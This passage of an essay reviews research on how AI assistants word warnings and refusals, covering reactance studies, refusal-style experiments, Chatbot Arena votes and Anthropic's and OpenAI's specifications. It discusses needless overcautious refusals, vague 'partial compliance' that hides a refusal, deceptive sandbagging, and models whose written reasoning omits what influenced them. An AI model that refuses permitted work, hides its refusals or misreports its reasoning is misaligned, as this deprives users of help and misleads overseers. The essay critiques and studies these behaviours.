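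Legate and colleagues argue that small effects on feelings could add up across populations, but the effects on intentions probably would not. An AI company should therefore word its warnings gently because that is a better way to treat people, but it should not expect the wording to change behaviour much.

### Giving the choice back

Controlling language is clear, so several researchers have tried to keep the direct instruction and then reduce the resistance it provokes. Miller and colleagues (2007) had college students read a message urging them to exercise. For some, the message ended with a freedom-restoring line: "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Others read a neutral sentence about the next step of the study. The students who read the freedom-restoring line felt less threatened.

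Later results were mixed. In a 2017 experiment on recycling, a similar ending made a forceful message feel less threatening but had no effect on a mild one. In a study of radio advertisements for organ donation, it did not help, though Reynolds-Tylus notes that the ending had fewer than ten words, compared with more than fifty in the other experiments. Such an ending seems to work mainly by undoing harm done by the rest of the message, so an assistant that avoids controlling language has less need of it.

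A better-known version of the idea is the "but you are free" technique, in which someone makes a request, such as asking a stranger for bus fare, and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies and more than 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, it found that the phrase doubled the chance of a yes. VICE's *Get what you want from people* suggested that the technique might make most other techniques unnecessary.

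A newer analysis is much less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) combined 52 experiments and found an average effect of g = 0.44, with larger effects for face-to-face requests. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average was g = 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.40. That range includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as the overall average. Fillon and colleagues also estimated that experiments like these should produce a significant result only about 6% of the time, much like the underpowered studies of self-directed practice that McKay and colleagues examined. Even if the phrase helps someone asking for bus fare in the street, it may not help a chatbot.

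Combining the phrase with another persuasion technique may not help either. *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?* tested it with social proof (telling people what others do) in requests for charitable donations. The paper found that the two did not reinforce each other and suggests that they may work against each other. "It's up to you, but most people choose the slower plan" does seem to offer less freedom than "It's up to you" alone.

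Offering an actual choice has worked better in the few studies that tried it. In a 2015 experiment, students who read that they could protect their skin with sunscreen or clothing felt less threatened than students who read about only one option. The benefit was larger when the wording was controlling. In another experiment, people who could choose from a list of five ways to save energy or water felt less threatened than people who were told to do all five.

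Some remedies reduce resistance in ways an honest assistant should avoid. Stories provoke less reactance than arguments, and one common explanation is that they make the intention to persuade harder to notice. If so, the gain comes partly from covert steering. Jokes leave the aim visible but can increase resistance. The vaccine experiment also tested a joke about surviving the ball pit as a child. People who found it funny showed less reactance, but the joke also increased reactance independently of how funny people found it, and this second effect was almost twice as large.

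### When "it's your choice" is untrue

Experimenters usually add a freedom-restoring line to a request that people can refuse. An assistant may be tempted to use the same line when the person no longer has a choice. If the fitness app will only produce slow plans, "it's your choice which plan you follow" is false within the app. The line may still make the person feel freer, but it would then reduce resistance by misinforming them.

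The line can also be true but misleading. A bank's assistant might tell a customer, "You are free to decline the new terms", without mentioning that the bank will close the account of anyone who does. The customer can decline, but needs to know about the closure to decide. In other cases the law requires the action, and an assistant that tells a driver that wearing a seat belt is up to them is misstating the law.

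The assistant would be more honest if it named the part of the decision that is still open. The fitness app could say, "This app only makes slower plans. You can still decide how much you want to lose before the wedding, or use something else." This is less general and less reassuring than "you are free to decide", but it tells the person which choices they still have. If no part of the decision is open, the assistant should leave the line out and acknowledge the limit.

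Telling people "but you are free" to refuse is honest when they have a real choice, but getting more of them to agree doesn't show that they decided well. Researchers test the phrase by counting how many people agree to a request. If it does double the number who hand over bus fare, it may have reassured them that they could refuse, or it may have made refusing feel less polite. Either effect could raise agreement without helping people understand the decision better.

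### Polite, blunt and hesitant chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from leaflets, posts and advertisements. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested wording in a chatbot that tells people to reconsider a plan. Each of the 158 participants, recruited in the United States, had two short conversations, one about a personal matter (diet, sleep or money) and one about a matter affecting society (travel, water use or civic involvement). In one scenario, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now wanted fast food. In another, they had resolved to cut their emissions but were planning to fly to see a relative.

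Participants typed their plan, and GPT-4o replied in one of three styles. The direct style told them what to do, as in "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite style made suggestions, such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, seemed to let disapproval slip out before correcting itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

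Participants rated the replies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also described how the reply had affected their plan. A researcher who did not know which chatbot each participant had used sorted these answers.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
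| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying the plan would change | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers saying the reply had no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot provoked the least anger, felt the least threatening and was rated the most persuasive. Its differences from the direct style were medium to large (d = 0.70 for anger, 0.77 for threat and 0.81 for persuasiveness). One person told to go to bed said they wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew it was right. Another did not want "a technological parent". The direct style was less persuasive on societal issues than on personal ones, and one participant felt the chatbot had no right to push them to vote.

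Ratings of whether the message had grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think did not differ significantly. Politeness made people more willing to change their plans without making them think harder about those plans, at least by their own account. That is useful to a designer who wants people to follow advice, but it isn't evidence that they were deciding any better.

The study also has a serious confound. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it did not need to give reasons, but gave the other two no such instruction. A polite reply could mention that a lighter meal might be healthier, while the direct one gave only orders. The polite chatbot's advantage may therefore come partly from giving reasons. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that participants mostly commented on style.

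There are other reasons for caution. Participants acted out plans the researchers had given them and only said what they would do. The test on changed plans also treated 316 answers as independent, although each person gave two, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even the direct style provoked little anger, averaging well below the middle of the scale.

Participants called the polite chatbot "bland", "generic" and "monotone", hence the "boring" in the title, and some said they would probably forget what it told them. A few found it patronising despite its politeness. Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between avoiding reactance and keeping people engaged. The evidence that politeness reduces engagement is weaker. It rests mainly on ratings of surprise and on written comments, and people who received surprising replies did not report paying more attention.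 The researchers also did not test whether polite chatbots lose people's interest over weeks of use, which would be more worrying.

They present verbal leakage as a promising middle way, and some participants liked it. One compared it to a sarcastic friend who keeps you to your goals. But the style provoked about as much anger as the direct one, and more guilt than the polite one. One participant said the reply shamed them so much that they would probably not eat, which should rule the style out for advice about food.

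It also raises a question of honesty. The researchers designed the slips to create "a spontaneous and authentic impression", but the model is instructed to slip, and the effect depends partly on the reader mistaking a planned rebuke for an accidental one. An assistant can instead state its disagreement openly.

### Rewriting a warning

Suppose the person in the fitness app has found a three-week crash diet online and says they are starting tomorrow. The table shows two ways to word a warning, using the features that Ma and colleagues catalogued. Each column reads downwards as a complete warning.

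| Feature | Controlling | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Command or suggestion | "You must not start this diet." | "I'd suggest a slower diet, though I know the wedding date is fixed." |
| Absolute or specific claim | "Nobody can deny that it is dangerous." | "Losing weight this fast raises the risk of gallstones." |
| Exclamation or plain statement | "Crash diets never work!" | "People often regain much of the weight afterwards." |
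| Denying or describing the choice | "You have to follow the slower plan." | "You could aim for three kilograms by the wedding, then decide whether to carry on." |

The supportive version is longer because it contains more information, and it states the risk plainly. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", which writers often use to avoid pressure, make a message feel less controlling but also make it easier to misread. "Perhaps this diet might not be ideal" could mean that the diet is dangerous or that the assistant prefers another one. Tentative words belong in the recommendation, where the person may reasonably disagree. In a statement of risk, they should appear only if the evidence is uncertain.

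The same distinction helps with people who find polite assistants too soft. Several participants in the chatbot study wanted more firmness, and one had expected the chatbot to say how bad it is to look at a screen before bed. An assistant can be firm about the facts and still leave the decision to the person. It could add, "I think this plan is a bad idea," which is blunt but doesn't tell the person what they have to do.

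### When a command is better

Two weeks into the diet, the same person writes that they have severe pain under their ribs, a fever and yellowing eyes. These can be signs of an infected bile duct, so the assistant should reply with a command, "Go to an emergency department now." Acknowledging their feelings first, or listing options, would waste time and might suggest that waiting is reasonable.

None of the experiments tested emergencies, so the case for using a command in one rests on judgment. The estimated harm from controlling language is small, while a misunderstood warning could lead to someone's death. The person almost certainly wants to be well, so the command serves a goal they already have. There is also only one sensible thing to do, which is rarely true when someone is choosing a diet. The command can still come with a short reason, such as "This could be a serious infection."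 A longer explanation can wait until the person is on their way to get help.

These conditions exclude most uses of urgent language in software. A red banner saying "You must act now!" about a missed workout uses the tone of an emergency for something that can wait, and people may well learn to ignore that tone. Commands also work poorly when people's values differ, as with voting or flying to see family. An assistant may have the facts about emissions, but it cannot determine how much a visit to an elderly parent is worth to the user.

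People can also ask for a blunt assistant. Cox and colleagues cite research suggesting that people resist commands less when they expect an assertive speaker, and they propose letting users choose between a "coach-like" and an "assistant-like" style at the start. Someone who picks the coach has agreed to hear "Put the phone down and go to bed". The choice should be easy to reverse, because someone who agrees to that tone one evening may not welcome it every night.

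Without such a choice, a company should not assume that its regular users will tolerate more pressure than newcomers. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found that committed customers felt more pressure to comply with assertive advertisements than uncommitted ones did, because they expected to feel guilty if they ignored the message. This pressure increased reactance, and the customers liked the brand less and allocated less money to it. People who talk to the same assistant every day may react similarly, though the research did not involve assistants.

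## Declining a request in a form people accept

Unlike a warning, a refusal takes something away, so no wording is likely to make it welcome. Still, people react worst to a refusal without a reason, somewhat better to one with a reason, and best to a reply that also contains something useful.

### Ways of saying no

An assistant has four basic ways to decline to write the three-week crash diet. In a bare refusal, it declines and says nothing more. In an explained refusal, it adds a reason. In a redirection, it declines and offers something related, such as a slower plan. In partial compliance, it talks about dieting in general but leaves out anything the person could act on.

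Li and colleagues, who sorted 16 models' refusals by the reason given, also catalogued how the models worded them. They drew on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. People want others to think well of them, and they want to act without interference. Researchers in this field call these two wants a person's "face", and a refusal can threaten both. Human speakers usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge, or an explanation that delays the "no".

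The models did little of this. They stated 90% of their refusals outright, never hedged, and put an explanation first in only 3% of cases. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%.

Refusals also assign blame. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, no reason in 23%, a policy reason in 6% and a lack of capacity in 1%. Even when the request was about suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals called it wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Expressions of concern can also imply blame. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern implies the user is ill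 and may feel like condemnation, but they analysed only the models' replies and did not test how users react.

The models mostly made up for their bluntness by being useful. In 55% of refusals they offered to help with something else, and in 39% they supplied an alternative. An offer such as "I can suggest a safer plan" is less helpful because the user has to ask again to get the plan. The 39% is a rough figure, since the model that labelled the replies agreed only moderately with human coders about which ones supplied an alternative.

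### The penalty for refusing

Wester and colleagues ran two of the first experiments on how people react to different styles of refusal (*As an AI language model, I cannot*, 2024). One tested requests beyond a model's abilities, and the other tested requests that its policies restrict. They compared a brief denial with three longer styles: a factual explanation, an opinion about the request, and a diversion to something else. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diversion.

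User votes show how large the penalty for refusing can be. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier and searched 49,938 of these comparisons for refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, while replies that raised an ethical concern but then attempted the task won 27%.

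Among ethical refusals, longer ones won more often, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better. Pasch sensibly recommends avoiding stock phrases and giving context, reasons or alternatives. The evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks, because longer replies of all kinds won more often, by about 8 points per standard deviation, so voters may simply like length.

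Many of the refusals also seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. These included requests for jokes and for ways to cheat at video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, so voters were only slightly more tolerant when there was an obvious reason to refuse.

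Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they would elsewhere, because the voter can often read another model's answer next to the refusal. The votes also don't measure whether the preferred answer was good for the voter or anyone else, since someone who wants help with a scam will presumably vote for the model that provides it.

### Five replies compared

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared the four forms of refusal with a full answer in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they chose two topics and saw a request about each. They imagined a harmless motive for one request and a malicious one for the other. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student doing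 an assignment or a person writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

The chatbot fully answered one of the two requests and refused the other, using a reply GPT-4o had written in advance. The chatbots refused the malicious requests for some participants and the harmless ones for others. Each participant saw each form of refusal once and rated every reply on seven-point scales, producing 3,840 rated replies.

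For partial compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply that seemed cooperative but was deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Li and colleagues instead use "partial compliance" to mean a reply that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for.

The table shows how far each refusal moved the average rating from that of a full answer.

| Rating | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
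|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Feeling disturbed | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

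Partial compliance did best on every measure and bare refusal did worst. Explained refusals and redirections scored almost the same, though redirections were slightly more helpful and explained refusals were clearly more transparent. Giving a reason recovered more than half the transparency that a bare refusal lost, but less than a quarter of the satisfaction. People seem to appreciate knowing why an assistant declined, but they still want what they asked for.

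Partial compliance even scored slightly higher on transparency than an explained refusal, although it concealed that it was a refusal. The partially compliant replies also contained some information on the subject and may have been longer, so the experiment can't show whether people liked the lack of an explicit "no" or liked getting some of what they wanted.

The requests were mostly harmless. Besides vaccines, participants asked about classic jokes, ways to make fire without matches and the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing to explain a balanced diet would seem strange whatever the motive, so the experiment mainly measures how people react to needless refusals. People might react quite differently to a refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

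### Whether motive matters

The form of the reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motive explained less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting harmful intent.

However, two effects cancel out in the overall average. The next table shows the expected satisfaction for each combination of reply and motive, relative to a full answer to a harmless request. Each value is a sum of terms from the researchers' regression.

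| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Bare refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People who had a malicious motive in mind were somewhat less satisfied with a full answer and minded an open refusal less, as one would expect if they thought they deserved to be refused. The paper concludes the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to being refused, because it interprets some of the regression terms separately. In this design the terms only make sense together, since whether the chatbot made the right decision depends on both the reply and the motive.

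The user's motive therefore matters more than the main result suggests, though still less than the form of the refusal. Even so, participants playing someone with bad intentions were far more satisfied with full answers than with any refusal, so a company that trained its assistant purely to satisfy users would be training it to help such people.

### What training rewards

Zheng and colleagues also looked at which replies training encourages. Developers often train an assistant to produce replies that score well with a reward model, a program that scores replies. The researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o rate all five kinds of reply to the same requests. Partial compliance often came last among the refusals. When the motive was malicious, several models ranked bare refusals first. Two reward models ranked full answers first even for requests that looked harmful, so developers who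 use different reward models may produce quite different assistants.

The nine assistants in the study rarely used partial compliance. The researchers see a gap between what training rewards and what users prefer, and they recommend partial compliance as a design principle. The gap is real, but it doesn't show that the reward models are wrong. It may be reasonable to give a low score to a deliberately vague reply and a high score to an open refusal of a malicious request. The ratings do support giving people more help within a refusal. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested often do this already by supplying an alternative.

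### When giving a reason stops helping

An assistant may also decline because it does not know the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals over a longer session in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Their 599 participants each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, together with an AI system's replies. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

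The unexplained refusal was a single sentence saying that the system could not answer. The explained version added that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals in 18 exchanges | Without a reason | With a reason | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18 |

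The gain for frequent refusals was not statistically significant, and it was significantly smaller than the gain for rare refusals. Explanations may lose their effect when people are already losing patience. Or repetition may have made the reasons less effective, since people who received four refusals saw each of the two stock reasons twice, while people who received two saw each only once. More specific reasons might have stayed effective for longer.

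Even the larger gain makes little difference to a whole session, because it applies to only two of the 18 replies:

0.68 × 2/18 ≈ 0.08

Replies in the group without refusals had an average satisfaction of 3.38. Replacing the two unexplained refusals with replies of that standard would therefore raise the session average by about three times as much:

(3.38 − 1.23) × 2/18 ≈ 0.24

If an assistant often refuses unnecessarily, its developers would do better to reduce those refusals than to improve its explanations. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

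However, half of the replies behind the 3.38 were false. In every group that received refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they apparently valued getting a definite answer even when they had some doubts about it. If developers train a model on ratings like these, it may learn to guess. A refusal is needless only if the assistant could have given a correct and safe answer instead.

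Refusing did not make participants trust the system's answers more either. They rated its answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused, though they might have taken its willingness to admit ignorance as a sign of reliability. However, refusals did not, on average, lower people's overall opinion of the system.

The exception was people with a strong need for closure, meaning they prefer definite answers to uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did. They were also less able to tell true answers from false ones, so the users who most want an assistant to stop refusing may also be the most easily misled by its guesses.

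### Reasons that fit the task

Stock explanations like these could follow almost any question. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied reasons tied to a particular kind of work. Twenty-two creative writers brought their own unfinished pieces and the requests they would normally make, such as asking for a story outline. A chatbot first answered the requests, then refused them, although they were harmless, so that the researchers could see whether a refusal could make writers think about when to use AI.

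Each refusal explained why the request was inappropriate for an AI, described what a human could bring to the task that an AI could not, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting. The writers generally wanted both an explanation and alternatives. But the same refusal could appeal to one writer and annoy another, depending on their beliefs about writing. Those who valued originality or self-reliance were more open to a refusal when they had asked for new ideas. Many saw fact-finding and grammar as proper jobs for a computer and disliked being refused help with them. Several also wanted more detail about the suggested activities so they could learn to do the work themselves.

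Timing mattered too. One writer expected to give up more easily if the refusal came at the start, when their ideas were still unclear. Another said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew how to do what they had asked for. Writers also differed on tone. Some wanted a neutral tool and felt scolded by opinions, others liked encouragement, and a few enjoyed harsh criticism as a challenge.

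For the fitness app, this suggests using what the person has said about their training. "You would lose muscle by cutting weight this fast, and you said you want to keep lifting" gives a lifter a better reason than a general remark about health. The app should give this reason, like any other, only if it is the actual reason for declining.

The study was small and exploratory, and the writers knew in advance that the chatbot would refuse. Every refusal contained both kinds of explanation and the alternatives, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. But Qin and colleagues measured acceptance, which is more informative than satisfaction. They counted a writer as accepting a refusal if the writer was willing to reflect on where to get help instead of looking for a way around it. After one refusal, a writer who had planned to accept the AI's changes decided to look for real experiences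 to draw on first.

None of this justifies refusing harmless requests without warning in order to improve people's habits. Unless a writer has asked for occasional resistance, refusing takes a choice away from them and imposes someone else's view of good writing.

### Whether explanations change what people do

The best evidence on later behaviour comes from the discussion site Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed a sample of 32 million posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). Many of the explanations taught people what the community expected. Moderators were less likely to remove later posts by people who had received an explanation.

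*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, found that people who received an explanation for the removal of their post were more likely to think it fair and to say they would post again. People who had read the community's guidelines beforehand responded similarly. An assistant could likewise state its limits early. If the fitness app showed its maximum rate of weight loss when people entered a goal, fewer would ask for a plan it won't write.

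Explanations may also help people they aren't addressed to. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) matched people in two large Reddit communities, r/AskReddit and r/science, who had seen explanations of why other people's posts were removed with similar people who had not. Those who had seen explanations went on to post more. Conversations with an assistant are usually private, so its users rarely get this benefit.

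None of these studies randomly assigned explanations. Moderators who explain may run friendlier communities, or may explain mainly to people who seem likely to listen. The effect of the wording may also depend on the offence. In one analysis in *Who, Why, and How* (2026), the same shift in style was associated with more resistance when moderators had removed a post for its formatting and less when they had removed it as harmful or illegal. *Who, Why, and How* covers 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, which is enough to detect very small patterns, but sample size alone does not show that the wording caused them.

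Even with these weaknesses, a fall in later removals is better evidence than a favourable rating, because it suggests that people understood the rule. The parallel with AI is incomplete, since a Reddit user has usually finished the post and can apply the lesson only to the next one, while a person talking to an assistant can change the request immediately. Someone who learns why the app declined a three-week plan can ask for a twelve-week one, though a person with bad intentions could use the same information to disguise a request.

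### One request, declined in four ways

In the table, the fitness app declines the request for a plan to lose ten kilograms in three weeks. We assume the real reason is the risk of gallstones.

| Form | Reply | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | The most frustrating form. The person doesn't learn whether the problem is the speed, the amount or the app. |
| Explained refusal | "I won't write that plan, because losing weight this fast can cause gallstones." | Seems more open, but only somewhat more satisfying. The person can weigh the risk. |
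| Redirection | "I won't write that plan, but here is one for losing three kilograms by the wedding." | About as satisfying as a reason, and slightly more helpful. The person still doesn't know what was wrong with the original goal. |
| Partial compliance | "Weight loss depends on eating fewer calories than you use, and results vary from person to person." | The least frustrating form. The person may not realise that the app has declined, and learns nothing about the risk. |

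An explanation and a redirection work well together because the person learns why the app declined and still gets an alternative. The app could say, "I won't write a plan for ten kilograms in three weeks, because losing weight this fast can cause gallstones. Here is one for three kilograms by the wedding." The creative writers wanted this combination, but Zheng and colleagues did not include it among their five replies. It would be easy to test, and it might close much of the gap with partial compliance, which also gives the person something to use.

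Such a test should use people's own requests. Participants in Zheng's experiment lost nothing when a chatbot refused to tell them classic jokes, and the researchers could not confirm that people stayed in their assigned roles. Someone with a real wedding in three weeks might be much angrier, or grateful for the warning.

The care taken over a refusal should also extend beyond one exchange. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health, surveying 32 users and 21 professionals and interviewing 16 of them. They describe a refusal as an experience with five stages: what the person expects from the assistant, the moment of refusal, its wording, any referral to other help, and what happens afterwards. A polite refusal can still fail at a later stage, for instance if the app suggests a dietitian the person cannot afford.

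Reactions may also change over time. Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the psychological effects of refusals that others had described in the news or on Reddit, using a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the following days, weeks or months. The raters were judging other people's experiences, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the cases came from complaints. But if people come to see some refusals as useful, a satisfaction rating taken a few seconds after the refusal won't capture that change.

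## Saying truthfully that help is withheld, and why

People liked partial compliance best of the forms of refusal, but it is the only one in which the assistant never says it is refusing. An honest assistant can be just as tactful, but it has to tell the user that something is missing.

### Three separate disclosures

An assistant that withholds help can tell the user that it is doing so, what it is leaving out, and why. If it answers a single request with "I can't help with that", the user knows what help was withheld but not the reason. A government file with blacked-out lines shows readers where text is missing, but not what it was about. The fitness app's vague remarks about calories don't tell the user any of the three.

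People most need to know that something is missing, because that is enough for them to look elsewhere. Someone who knows that the app has declined their plan can ask a dietitian, even if they never learn the reason. If they thought they had a full answer, they would have no reason to ask anyone else. Admitting the gap takes only a few words, so an assistant nearly always owes people that admission, unless it would itself reveal a secret.

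When an assistant answers only part of a request, it should say which part it has left out, unless naming that part would be dangerous. Suppose a user asks what to check before starting an 800-calorie diet and mentions that they take blood pressure tablets. The app's owner has barred the assistant from discussing medicines, so it lists four general checks. Adding "I've left some things out" would be true but not much use, because the user couldn't tell what was missing. If the assistant instead says "I can't advise on your tablets here, so ask a pharmacist before you start", the user knows what to ask about and whom to ask. They need to know because blood pressure can fall on a diet this strict, and their usual dose may become too strong.

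The case for giving the reason varies more. An assistant should give the reason when it would change what the person does next. If an app declines because of the risk of gallstones, leaving that out withholds safety information. The user also needs the reason if it could be mistaken. If the app declines because it has recorded a weight of 50 kilograms instead of 80, only the user can correct it. The reason matters much less when a recipe app won't discuss sports news, because the user can look up the score somewhere else.

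### The illusion of compliance

Zheng and colleagues write that their deliberately vague form of partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". They defend it mainly as tact, citing research in which people use similar tactics when a plain refusal would strain a relationship. They also argue that it works well when an assistant cannot tell what the user intends. This argument has some force, because an innocent person gets general information without being accused, and a malicious one gets nothing usable and no clear boundary to test.

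The argument from tact is weaker, because tactful refusals between people usually work only if the listener recognises them. If someone asks a friend for help with moving house and hears "I've got a lot on this weekend", they understand that the friend is refusing and ask somebody else. If they took it as a yes, they would be left without help. Users share no such convention with an assistant, so they may take a vague answer as the best the model can do, or as all there is to know. Research on politeness therefore supports refusing gently, but it doesn't support hiding the refusal.

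The main objection to hiding a refusal is that people act on answers they believe to be complete. The user with the blood pressure tablets sees a list that looks complete, works through it and starts the diet. Hidden refusals are also hard to correct, because nobody complains about a refusal they haven't noticed, and the developer may never learn that the assistant is withholding harmless information. A company that counted refusals would see the number fall as more of them were hidden, although its assistant had become no more helpful.

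The experiment could not detect these drawbacks, because participants rated each reply immediately and never had to rely on it. That may also explain why they found partial compliance fairly transparent, since people cannot object to an omission they don't know about. Researchers could improve the test by showing participants what the reply left out and asking them to rate it again. They could also set a task that depends on the missing part and see who notices.

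The app could say what it is withholding and still keep most of its tact. For example, it could give its general advice and add, "I've left out daily calorie targets for a loss this fast, because it can cause gallstones." Zheng and colleagues did not test replies with this kind of explanation, so their results don't show how much it would lower satisfaction. Even a large drop would not justify omitting the explanation, because people cannot reflect on a limit they do not know about.

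### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, though it need not give its reasons. They call it "deceptively sandbagging" if Claude deliberately does worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can seek help elsewhere. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, would break these rules.

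Anthropic explains its rules to Claude more than it requires Claude to explain refusals to users. Askell and Carlsmith try to give the model reasons for its rules, partly because they expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A user who gets an unexplained refusal might draw the same conclusion about Claude. The difference can be defended, because some users would exploit a reason to get round a rule. But the constitution also asks Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults", which favours giving the reason unless there is a specific case against it.

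OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 goes further on giving reasons. For most restricted requests, models should briefly explain why they cannot answer fully, then give as much safe help as they can, which OpenAI calls a "safe completion". A short refusal is enough when the user has stated a harmful aim. By default, the Spec also bans lies of omission, meaning deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI approves of "I can't answer in miles, but" followed by the distance in kilometres. It rejects a reply that gives only the kilometres, because leaving out the conflict misleads the user.

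OpenAI's exceptions are wider than Anthropic's. Developers can override the honesty default by explicit instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to hide that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when honesty conflicts with secrecy, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (an outright falsehood) and revealing confidential information. It permits lying only about information hazards and instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential, and the user cannot see which instructions are marked.

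*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in how OpenAI trains its models. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based largely on the user's apparent intent. The newer method focuses on the reply, penalising unsafe content and rewarding safe replies for being helpful, including refusals that inform the user and offer an alternative. This should produce more useful refusals, but a vague answer that hides its gaps could also score as safe and helpful if the grader missed them. Developers would need to check for that separately.

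| Question | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model admit that it is withholding help? | Yes | By default, with exceptions for confidential instructions and dangerous information |
| Must it give a reason? | No, if it judges silence prudent | Usually a brief one, but not when the user states a harmful aim |
| May it pass off weaker work as its best? | No | Not by default, since this would mislead by omission |
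| Can an operator change this? | It can restrict the help, but users should still learn what Claude cannot help with | Yes, by explicit instruction |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Spec. The December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both companies also concede that their models do not always follow the rules, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of how the models will behave. Outsiders can still use them as a standard for testing the models.

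### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Requiring models to explain their refusals helps only if the explanations are true. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how faithfully models report what influenced them. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

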